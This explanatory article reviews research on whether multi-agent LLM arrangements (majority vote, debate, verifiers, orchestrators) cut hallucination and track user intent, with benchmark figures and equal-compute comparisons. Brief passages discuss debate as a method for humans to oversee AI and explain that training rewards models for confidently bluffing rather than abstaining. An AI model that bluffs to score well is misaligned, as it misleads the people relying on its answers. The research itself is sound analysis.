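# Do multi-agent AI systems reduce hallucination and follow user intent better?

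## What multi-agent systems, hallucination and user intent are

In a multi-agent AI system, two or more AI agents work on a single job, and they either pass their outputs to one another or a program combines them. Developers build these systems partly because they hope the systems will make fewer false statements and produce results closer to what the user wanted. Several agents cost more to run than one, so the useful comparison is with a single model that gets the same resources. That model may improve just as much when it has extra time to work.

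Each agent runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate how likely each possible next piece of text is, given what came before. To answer a question, the model uses these probabilities to pick the next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, so the same model can answer the same question differently on a second run.

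An agent is a language model that takes steps towards a goal, using instructions and often tools such as web search or a database. *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide for businesses from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the usual cycle. The user sets a task, and the agent plans, acts through its tools, observes the results and adjusts. It repeats this until it finishes or reaches a stopping condition, such as a pause for human review.

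### Why a model states falsehoods fluently

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the evidence given to the model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, without marking any of these as a guess. The correct date is in the autumn.

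The explanation begins with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns statistical patterns from a large collection of text. Spelling follows recurring patterns, so the model rarely gets it wrong. But birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. It learns how to phrase a sentence about a birthday without learning the date, so it writes a false sentence that is as well formed as a true one.

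Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing the production of statements with the easier job of sorting them. They imagine a test in which half the items come from real text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are plausible errors picked at random. The model serves as the sorter: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

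err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of test items it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small as well. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore produce many false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a model fresh from pretraining to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Real training text also contains errors, which can only increase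 hallucination.

Abstention means declining to answer because one does not know or because the evidence is insufficient. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless and a very poor fit to the text it learned from.

Developers use the second stage, post-training, to make the model helpful and often to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think the incentives favor guessing over abstaining, because most tests of language models, like school exams, give no points for a blank. Developers also often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), those raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. This training can therefore reward a model more for making up a plausible answer than for admitting it doesn't know.

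Researchers disagree about how far hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Their strict definition counts any departure from a ground-truth function as a hallucination, so an honest "I don't know" would presumably count too wherever that function supplies an answer. The proof rules out an infallible model, but not one that seldom bluffs. The SHS paper also cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true/false questions.

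### False, unsupported, or beside the point

The invented birthdays are false statements about the world. To find the error, somebody has to check a source outside the conversation, such as a birth record or Kalai himself.

A statement can also lack support in a document the user has supplied. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to summarize her lease, and the summary includes a notice period of ninety days, though the lease sets none. Ninety days may be the custom in her city and might even apply to her, but the lease doesn't support the claim, and she can't tell that from the summary. Researchers often separate "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from "extrinsic" ones, which contradict the training data or outside reality. The ninety-day claim fits neither label neatly, because the lease contains no notice period for it to contradict. For someone relying on the summary,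 the practical test is whether the document supports the claim.

Suppose the tenant mentions that she is moving out in June and asks what it will cost to end the lease early. The agent reads the right clause and does the sum correctly, but it reports the cost of leaving today. This doesn't answer her question, yet a fact-checker with the lease would find no errors because every figure is accurate and supported by the lease.

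The agent missed the user's intent, which is what the user wants done, including unstated constraints and later changes of mind. The June date was in the conversation, but other constraints may never be mentioned. For example, the tenant would rather pay a little more than quarrel with her landlord, and an agent can learn this only by asking or by sensible inference. If she decides next week to stay until August, the June figure becomes wrong even though nobody made a mistake.

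People in the field often describe following user intent as a matter of alignment. In the wide sense, alignment means acting in accordance with human values. In the narrow sense, which is the one that applies to user intent, it means doing what a particular user wants. A system can be aligned in one sense but not the other. An agent that drafts exactly the misleading letter its user asked for is aligned in the narrow sense, and an agent with good values may still misread a simple request about a lease.

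### Five arrangements

The simplest way to use several agents is to have each answer the question independently and have a program pick the most common answer. This is called majority vote. It suits questions with short answers that a program can compare, such as whether the tenant may leave before the end of the term. Voting makes less sense for summaries of the lease, because no two would be worded alike.

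In a debate, the agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. In one published example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent answered that there were 225 gems in total, and the second gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the second agent's working, the first changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. Its last reply endorses the other agent's figures without explaining the error in 560, so the transcript doesn't show whether it found its mistake or just deferred to the other agent.

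Another way to divide the labour is to have a generator write the answer and a verifier judge it without producing an answer of its own. In the lease example, the verifier might look for the clause behind each sentence of the summary and send back the claim about ninety days' notice because no clause supports it.

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents (its subagents) and combines the results. One subagent might read the lease while another looks up local tenancy law and a third does the arithmetic. This can save time and lets each agent work on a smaller problem. But each subagent typically receives only what the orchestrator passes on, so the one doing the arithmetic gets the June date only if the orchestrator includes it.

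Finally, agents can share a workspace with none of them in charge. They read and edit a common document, task list or codebase, and each does whatever seems to need doing. Any agent that notices an error can correct it immediately, but agents that miss it will build on it.

Researchers have not fully agreed on what the names of these arrangements mean. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of debate and found no widely accepted definition of it. Some researchers require the agents to reach a consensus, while others put a judge in charge. For their review, Motger and colleagues required at least two agents to discuss the same task, with room for opposing arguments over multiple rounds. That excludes a single agent reflecting on its own work, a verifier that gives one-way feedback, and subagents that only pass along the results of separate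 subtasks. They also describe a multi-agent system as agents interacting in a shared environment, which would exclude a plain vote. The wider definition at the start of this section includes voting because it is the simplest alternative that a more elaborate system has to outperform. In practice, developers combine these arrangements, for example by having an orchestrator send its finished memo to a verifier.

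### The idea that agents will catch one another's mistakes

All five arrangements can be used in the hope that one agent will catch another's mistakes. The birthday example shows why this is reasonable. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, so anyone who compared them would know that at least two were wrong, even without knowing the real one. Comparing runs can therefore reveal errors that would not be apparent from a single answer.

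Kalai and colleagues also give a contrary example. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Ten independent trials all produced either 2 or 3, so any majority vote among them would have been wrong. Two models from other companies, Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, performed similarly. Models have improved since, but the problem is general. Agents can expose one another's mistakes when the mistakes differ, but a mistake they share looks confirmed because they agree on it.

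Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then all at OpenAI, originally proposed debate between AI systems in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. In their game, two agents each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one agent might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know anything about passports beforehand, because each agent has a reason to bring up whatever damages the other's case.

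The scheme rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regarded whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. Their evidence was an analogy from the theory of computation and a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which two agents competed to convince a simple classifier by revealing a few pixels each. With six pixels shown, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

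Ongoing research on debate as a method of oversight has had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3%, based on their prior beliefs, to 57.6% after a debate. Hearing a single expert argue for one answer did not produce such a gain. When groups of weaker language models judged instead, none of the procedures tested significantly improved their accuracy, regardless of the number of judges.

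In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, the source of the puzzle about the gems, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) later used debate to get better answers, without a judge or a contest. Several copies of one model answer a question, read each other's replies and revise, usually until they agree. Irving and colleagues had meant debate chiefly as a way to train agents, which could then answer without debating. Du and colleagues left the model unchanged and ran a new debate for every question. They hoped this would reduce hallucinations, because copies of a model tend to disagree about facts the model is unsure of, and trying to agree should lead them to correct or drop those facts. They reported gains on all six of their tests, and others took up the idea quickly. Of the studies that Motger and colleagues collected, 14 date from 2023, 57 from 2024 and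 70 from 2025, though the search ended in July of that year.

Businesses already use a rough version of the same idea. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes research by the market-research company GWI on UK business leaders, who use one AI to fact-check another although they know that AI makes mistakes. AI is an everyday tool for 81% of them, and 56% have made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Customer complaints followed for 35%, and 26% reported financial losses. These self-reported figures indicate how common the problem is, but not whether a second AI catches the errors. A survey by Databox (2026), which sells analytics software and so has an interest in the answer, found that an even higher share of business users, 74%, had made a decision or delivered a report or other work based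 on an AI-generated number that turned out to be wrong.

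## Setting up a fair test

To find out whether a second agent catches errors, a developer has to put the same questions to a system with that agent and one without it, and count the results. The comparison depends heavily on what the developer counts and how much work the single agent is allowed to do.

### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a system answers correctly. It counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so it rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues observed that most tests do. Someone who acts on every answer the system gives will care more about the share of those answers that are wrong, a measure that excludes abstentions.

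The test AA-Omniscience uses a different measure again, which it calls the hallucination rate. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define it as

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

The denominator contains every question that the system failed to get fully right. The rate therefore shows how often a system gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Suppose two systems each face 100 questions, and neither gives any partly right answers:

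| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 58 |
| Wrong | 30 | 12 |
| Abstained | 10 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 58% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucination rate | 75% | 29% |

System A is slightly more accurate but makes two and a half times as many false statements. Its two-point lead in accuracy could easily be due to chance, because with 100 questions the 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 60% is about ten points either way. The gap between 30 wrong answers and 12 is harder to attribute to chance.

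A low hallucination rate can mislead too. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at high effort had 39% and 81%. These figures imply about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions for Haiku and about 49 for GPT-5. Haiku guessed much less often when it didn't know the answer, but it also knew far fewer answers, so 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, against 56% for GPT-5, if we ignore partly right answers.

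Jackson and colleagues also combine the counts into a net score, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions. System A would score 30 and system B 46. One wrong answer cancels out one right answer, which may be too lenient for medical advice and too strict for brainstorming. A system that never answers would score zero, enough to have placed fourth among the 36 models at launch. A good evaluation reports all the raw counts so that readers can apply their own weights.

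The original AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer without documents or tools, and are told to answer only if they are confident and to abstain rather than give a wrong answer. Another model grades the answers. For one question, models must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton; the grader would mark "25" as partly right and "28.0" as wrong.

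In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing company behind AA-Omniscience, removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, and added new ones, so scores on this version are not comparable with earlier ones. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. Those figures imply about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of about 57%. GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy and has a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort share the lowest rate, 4%.

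Accuracy and guessing can also rise together. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% vs. 65.4%). But it also attempted more of the questions it didn't get right (72.6% vs. 63.6%). The two changes cancelled out in the net score.

Single models' rates of false statements run from 4% to 59%, so a developer may be able to cut false statements a great deal just by choosing a different model. If a multi-agent system's instructions let it abstain when its agents disagree, the single agent also needs permission to abstain. Otherwise the test may measure only the effect of that permission.

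Short factual questions cover only part of the problem. Artificial Analysis, in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, also checks each piece of work against its source documents. Work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. The tenant's accurate but irrelevant sum would still pass that check. To catch such a failure, the evaluator must also write down what the user wanted and score the result against that.

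### What counts as equal compute

If five agents outperform a single answer from one agent, the cause could be their communication or the extra computation. An equal-compute comparison gives the single agent as much computation as the group, for instance by having it answer several times and taking a majority vote.

But "as much" has several meanings. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, lists six resources that a study might match:

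- thinking tokens, where tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and thinking tokens are those it writes while working towards an answer
- total tokens, including everything the model reads
- money
- running time
- the number of independent attempts
- the use of outside tools, such as search engines or programs that test code.

No experiment can hold all six equal, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asks researchers to state which ones they will match before they see the results.

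The choice makes a practical difference. Suppose that three agents debate for three rounds, that the question takes 200 tokens and that each reply takes 300. The agents write nine replies, so nine independent answers would match the debate in tokens written. But after the first round, each agent also reads the other two agents' latest replies. For K agents and T rounds, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the number of single answers that use the same total number of tokens as

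k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the reply's share of the tokens in one answer, here 300/500 or 0.6. This gives about 16 answers. If the agents reread the whole debate each round, the figure rises to about 25. Matching by price gives another number again, because developers usually charge less for reading than for writing. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, which Artificial Analysis lists as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, the cheaper of these two debates would cost as much as 11 single answers.

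*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) shows that the measured benefit of debate can depend on the baseline. In tests on 23 small models, debates among three agents over three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of four tasks. Debate had no advantage over a majority vote of nine independent answers, and on one task it lost to the vote by 2.3 points. The two methods generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because the agents repeatedly reread the transcript.

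Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a similar pattern across nine published studies. In 123 cases, a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a baseline that answered several times. In 53 of those cases, the gain disappeared or became a loss against that stronger baseline. The multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 points less accurate than baselines with repeated answers or a matched budget. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) also reports that repeated independent answers consistently did better than agent-based methods at a fixed budget.

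A comparison can be useful even if the budgets don't match exactly. To show that communication helped, the multi-agent system must beat a baseline that had at least as much of each matched resource, so a debate that beats a single quick answer isn't enough. A baseline that used no more than the system is enough to show that communication didn't help in that test, as when a debate loses to a vote that used fewer resources.

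### Can messages add information?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well as several. Let Y be the right answer, C everything available to the single agent, including its own reasoning so far, and M the messages that agents pass to one another. If the agents derive their messages from C alone, then

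I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem in information theory. A summary of a lease, for example, can leave out a clause about notice, but it can't contain more information about the lease than the lease itself does.

Tran and Kiela then extend the argument from information to errors. Suppose a method of answering from the messages is wrong 20% of the time. An agent with access to C could match that error rate by writing the same messages itself and applying the same method, and it might have a better method available. So the lowest error rate achievable from C can't be higher than the lowest achievable from M.

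The mathematics is sound, but it assumes a reader that makes perfect use of its context, and language models don't. They can overlook a fact in the middle of a long document or be misled by an irrelevant one. Tran and Kiela allow for this by distinguishing C from the degraded version of it that a model effectively uses. The inequality doesn't guarantee that this degraded version is more informative than the messages. An agent that reads only ten pages may pass on a detail that an agent reading all three hundred would have missed.

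The argument also assumes that the agents bring in no new evidence. If one of them searches the web, runs a program or has a document that the single agent lacks, its messages can contain information that isn't in C. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that exchanges between agents can't add information about the answer when they all start with the same material and have no outside source. Separate evidence can help but doesn't guarantee a gain, since the agents still have to share it and interpret it correctly. A test of communication should give the single agent the same documents and tools if they fit. Otherwise the multi-agent system may win just because it had more evidence.

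The fixed budget is a different kind of premise because the inequality has no term for computation. A question asking for the product of two long numbers already contains all the information needed to answer it, yet a model that can take more steps is more likely to get it right. A multi-agent system with a larger budget could therefore win without contradicting the theorem. Even with equal budgets, the theorem doesn't determine which system will use its tokens better. In a typical debate, every agent keeps the full question alongside the messages, so the system need not lose any information, and the inequality allows a tie. The inequality rules out one explanation for a multi-agent advantage, but only experiments can show how real models perform.

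### One agent against five designs

Tran and Kiela tested four models from three families: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. They used questions from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that require connecting several facts. They kept only the MuSiQue questions with four steps, or "hops". Such a question might ask for the birthplace of the composer of the anthem of the country where a certain river rises.

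The single agent thought through each question in one pass. The five multi-agent designs divided the same thinking budget among their agents:

- In the sequential design, a planner split the question into steps, and agents worked through them in order, passing messages forward.
- In the subtask design, agents worked on separate parts at the same time.
- In the roles design, two agents tried to solve the question, one extracted facts and one looked for pitfalls.
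- In the debate, two agents answered and then criticized each other.
- In the ensemble, several agents answered independently and a judge chose the best answer.

In all but the ensemble, a further agent combined the results. Averaged over the four models and two collections, accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Thinking-token budget | One agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
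|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens, four of the five designs beat the single agent, with debate ahead by eight points. Tran and Kiela explain that none of the systems can produce a useful chain of reasoning with so few tokens. The multi-agent systems also write messages and answers that don't count as thinking, which may explain some of their lead.

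From 500 tokens up, the single agent has the best average, though its lead over debate shrinks from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.6 at 10,000. An exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue at 5,000 tokens, where debate reached 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. Prompting the single agent to consider different interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%. Tran and Kiela treat systems with overlapping confidence intervals as tied, a lenient standard that could miss a modest advantage for debate here.

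The budgets were caps that the systems didn't have to reach. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed about 220 to 290 tokens of thinking as a single agent and 480 to 570 in the sequential design. These counts are approximate because Google's interface doesn't reveal all of the model's thinking. If they are roughly right, the single agent did better with fewer tokens, which strengthens the case against the sequential design. Where debate won, the result is harder to interpret because the single agent may not have used its full budget.

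Tran and Kiela also compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers question by question on MuSiQue. The sequential design was right on 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, so dividing the work corrected some mistakes. But it was wrong on 124 that the single agent got right. It considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, which sometimes turned up the right answer and sometimes led it away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the right answer appeared in its intermediate work but not in its final reply.

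To test the premise about context, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B in four ways, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. When they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single agent did better than the sequential design. The gap narrowed at 50%, and at 70% the sequential design did better, most clearly with random replacements. When they deleted tokens instead, the single agent was still slightly ahead at the heaviest level, and it led at every level when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics.

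Messages written from damaged text can't restore the lost information, so the sequential design must have made better use of what remained. This supports the idea that dividing the work among agents can help when a single agent struggles to tell relevant text from misleading text. However, few users submit documents in which 70% of the words are random, and the more realistic test with irrelevant sentences didn't reverse the ranking.

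### A small lead for debate

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to multi-agent systems. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. A single answer with step-by-step working was right 64.3% of the time. A majority vote over ten answers reached 68.7%, and a two-round debate among four agents, using comparable compute, reached 70.0%. The best result, 71.4%, came from mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of the model answer, further copies read and merge those answers over several layers, and a last copy writes the final answer.

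Wunderlich and colleagues put the 95% margin of error for each of these figures at about plus or minus three points. If we treat the results as separate samples, two methods would have to differ by about four points before we could rule out chance at the same level, and neither debate nor mixture-of-agents beat the vote by that much. A question-by-question comparison could detect a smaller difference if every method answered the same 1,000 questions. Wunderlich and colleagues argue that the pattern matters more than any single comparison because it recurs across similar configurations, another benchmark and a smaller model. But they tried many combinations of agents and rounds and reported the best for each method. Choosing the best combination on the same questions used to score it tends to favor methods with more combinations to try.

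They measured compute by estimated running time. A model can process the text it reads in bulk but has to write one token at a time, so rereading adds relatively little to the estimate for debate. If the methods had been matched by total tokens, voting could have used more answers, although its results had already levelled off at around ten. The models were also of an older kind that doesn't reason at length before answering, and Wunderlich and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to reasoning models.

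The choice of questions affects how much any method can gain. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted the questions by how often a single pass solved them. Using 15 to 20 times the compute raised average accuracy across all the methods from 94.4% to 96.6% on the easy questions and from 8.4% to 17.4% on the hard ones. Using the budget for a better model can raise accuracy more than changing the method. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama stayed below 53% in every arrangement, while the 70-billion version reached 64.3% with a single answer.

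At equal compute, debate scores on average at most three points above or below the single-agent methods in these two studies, once the models have enough room to reason. Both studies measured accuracy rather than hallucination. Wunderlich and colleagues always selected one of the listed options as the final answer, so no system could abstain. A debate that replaced wrong answers with abstentions would have made fewer false statements but scored no higher on their test.

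### Checking a published claim

Someone reading that a multi-agent system "reduces hallucination" can check the following:

- The report gives the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for both systems. Accuracy alone can't support a claim about hallucination.
- Both systems had the same instructions about when to abstain.
- The single-agent baseline had at least as large a budget, for example through a majority vote, and the report names the resource it matched.
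- The report gives what each system actually used, if the budget was only a cap.
- Both sides had equally capable models and the same documents and tools.
- The gap is larger than the margin of error, and the researchers chose their settings on different questions from those they used for the final score.
- The questions resemble the intended work, including any need to check documents or follow a user's constraints.

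## Asking several times and taking a vote

The majority vote, which served as a baseline in several of these comparisons, is also the simplest multi-agent system to build. A developer needs only one model and a short program that does the following:

1. Put the same question to the model several times in separate conversations, so that no answer influences another. The model's choice of words must stay partly random, or the answers will all be nearly identical.
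2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Return the answer of the largest group.
4. If the largest group's share of the answers falls below a threshold, abstain.

Without the last step, the procedure goes by the name self-consistency, from a 2023 paper by Xuezhi Wang and others.

The second step is easy when answers are short. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) groups mathematical answers by whether they are equal as expressions, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as one answer, and multiple-choice answers by the option chosen. Answers in ordinary language are harder to group. If three runs tell a tenant to give "two months' notice" and two tell her "60 days", the program has to decide whether they agree. For most purposes they do, but two months from 1 July is 62 days, so 60 days' notice could be too short.

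### Why a vote can beat its voters

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the basic argument in 1785, with juries in mind. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of N voters independently picks the right one with probability p. If N is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N. For five voters who are each right 70% of the time, the chances of exactly three, four and five right votes are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%, which add up to 83.7%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 31.7%, so the group does worse than any of its members. Adding voters pushes the result towards certainty when p is above one half and towards zero when it is below.

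When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a five-vote poll with ties broken at random picks the right answer 51% of the time. Each vote is no more likely to be right than in the 31.7% case, but the wrong votes are now split among three answers.

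Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a general version. Let K be the number of possible answers, and let Δ be the probability of the right answer minus that of the most popular wrong one. If Δ is positive and N > K/Δ², their Theorem 1 states that

P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N · (Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

With enough votes, the right answer will almost certainly win if it is more probable than any other answer, even if its probability is well below one half. The proof shows that the right answer must come first when the vote shares are close enough to the underlying probabilities, then uses a standard inequality to limit how often they differ by more than that.

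The number of votes needed can be large. In the example with four answers, Δ is 0.2, so the theorem guarantees nothing until there are more than 100 votes, and it takes about 1,000 to guarantee 99%. Real votes do better than this conservative bound, but the bound provides no assurance for a panel of five.

Choi and colleagues also measured the effect of taking five votes. Averaged over seven tests, voting raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 72% to 77%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 62% to 72%. The gains varied widely between tests. On arithmetic, Qwen rose from 81% to 99%, more than the 95% that Condorcet's formula predicts, presumably because wrong answers can be many different numbers, splitting the wrong votes. On medical exam questions, the formula predicts a rise from 79% to 93%, but voting reached only 79.4%.

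The likely reason is that 79% is an average over questions. A model that always gets the same four of five questions right and always gets the fifth wrong is 80% accurate with or without voting. The theorem assumes that voters err independently, but copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured the effect of voting on each of 198 graduate-level science questions, using 64 answers per question from each of two small models. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama 3 8B's from 27.3% to 31.3%. Yet it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. When a model's most common answer is wrong, a single try will sometimes produce the right one, but a vote will usually select the wrong one. The averages rose only because the gains on the other questions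 were larger, as much as 70 points on a few. A developer whose average rises slightly after adding a vote should therefore check which questions got worse, especially if some matter more than others.

### Scattered guesses and repeated mistakes

The effect on hallucination depends on the same distinction. For facts the model never learned, a vote can prevent a false statement without finding the true one, but only if the system may decline to answer. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, no date had more than a third of the votes. A program that had to pick one would have stated a false date, but a program that required half the votes would have abstained.

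A wrong count of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" would have passed the same threshold, because all ten answers were one of two wrong numbers, so at least one of those numbers got half the votes or more. An invented detail tends to change from one sample to the next because no version of it is much more probable than the others. A learned misconception is the model's most probable answer, so it recurs across samples.

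Researchers had already built hallucination detectors on the first half of this observation. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, draws further responses to the same prompt and treats a statement as suspect when they diverge from it. Semantic entropy, from Kuhn and colleagues in the same year, groups answers that imply each other and measures how widely they spread over the groups:

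H = −Σ p_c · ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, an even split between two meanings scores 0.69, and ten different meanings score 2.30. Both methods need only the model's own output, which made them attractive when there was no reference text to check against.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors catch errors that a model repeats. They took wrong answers from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and asked each model the same question 15 more times. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 replies repeated it. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied but only 0.36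 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. It can fall below 0.5 because replies that repeat an error don't vary in meaning, while some right answers vary a little.

Tan and colleagues also compared nine models ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If that pattern continues, checking for inconsistency will catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes as models improve.

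*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement is a useful but weak sign of correctness, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85 on data from GPT-4.1 and five open models. It also tests whether samples agree on wrong answers because the model has a fixed set of preferences for each question and every sample draws from it independently. This explanation reproduced nearly all of the wrong agreement in the open models. In GPT-4.1 it accounted for 81–93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59–78% on competition mathematics, although the GPT-4.1 data came from a different sampling procedure, which may explain part of the difference from the open models. Where this explanation holds, extra samples only measure the same preferences more precisely.

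All of a model's answers to a question can agree and still be wrong. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder set for medical experts, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On MedQA, measuring the spread of answers by entropy (AUROC 0.681) was hardly better than taking the largest group's share (0.677).

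When the first eight answers differed, the system ran further rounds, showing the model its earlier answers and new documents until all eight answers agreed or eight rounds had passed. Final agreement was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.512), because the system kept going until it had agreement or ran out of rounds. The error rate was 13.4% when the first answers were unanimous and 58.2% when the process ended in the fourth round. Developers who use agreement to measure confidence should therefore record it among the first, independent answers.

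Wang and colleagues looked for errors among the unanimous answers by retrieving documents that argued against each one and asking the model again. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed for 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. The difference is useful, but most of the shared mistakes remained. All these results come from small or older models, so the exact rates may differ for the flagship models of late 2026.

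### Voting on long texts

Choi and colleagues also tested agents on summarizing news articles. Summaries have no discrete answers to count, so the researchers reported the best single agent's score for each round instead of a vote.

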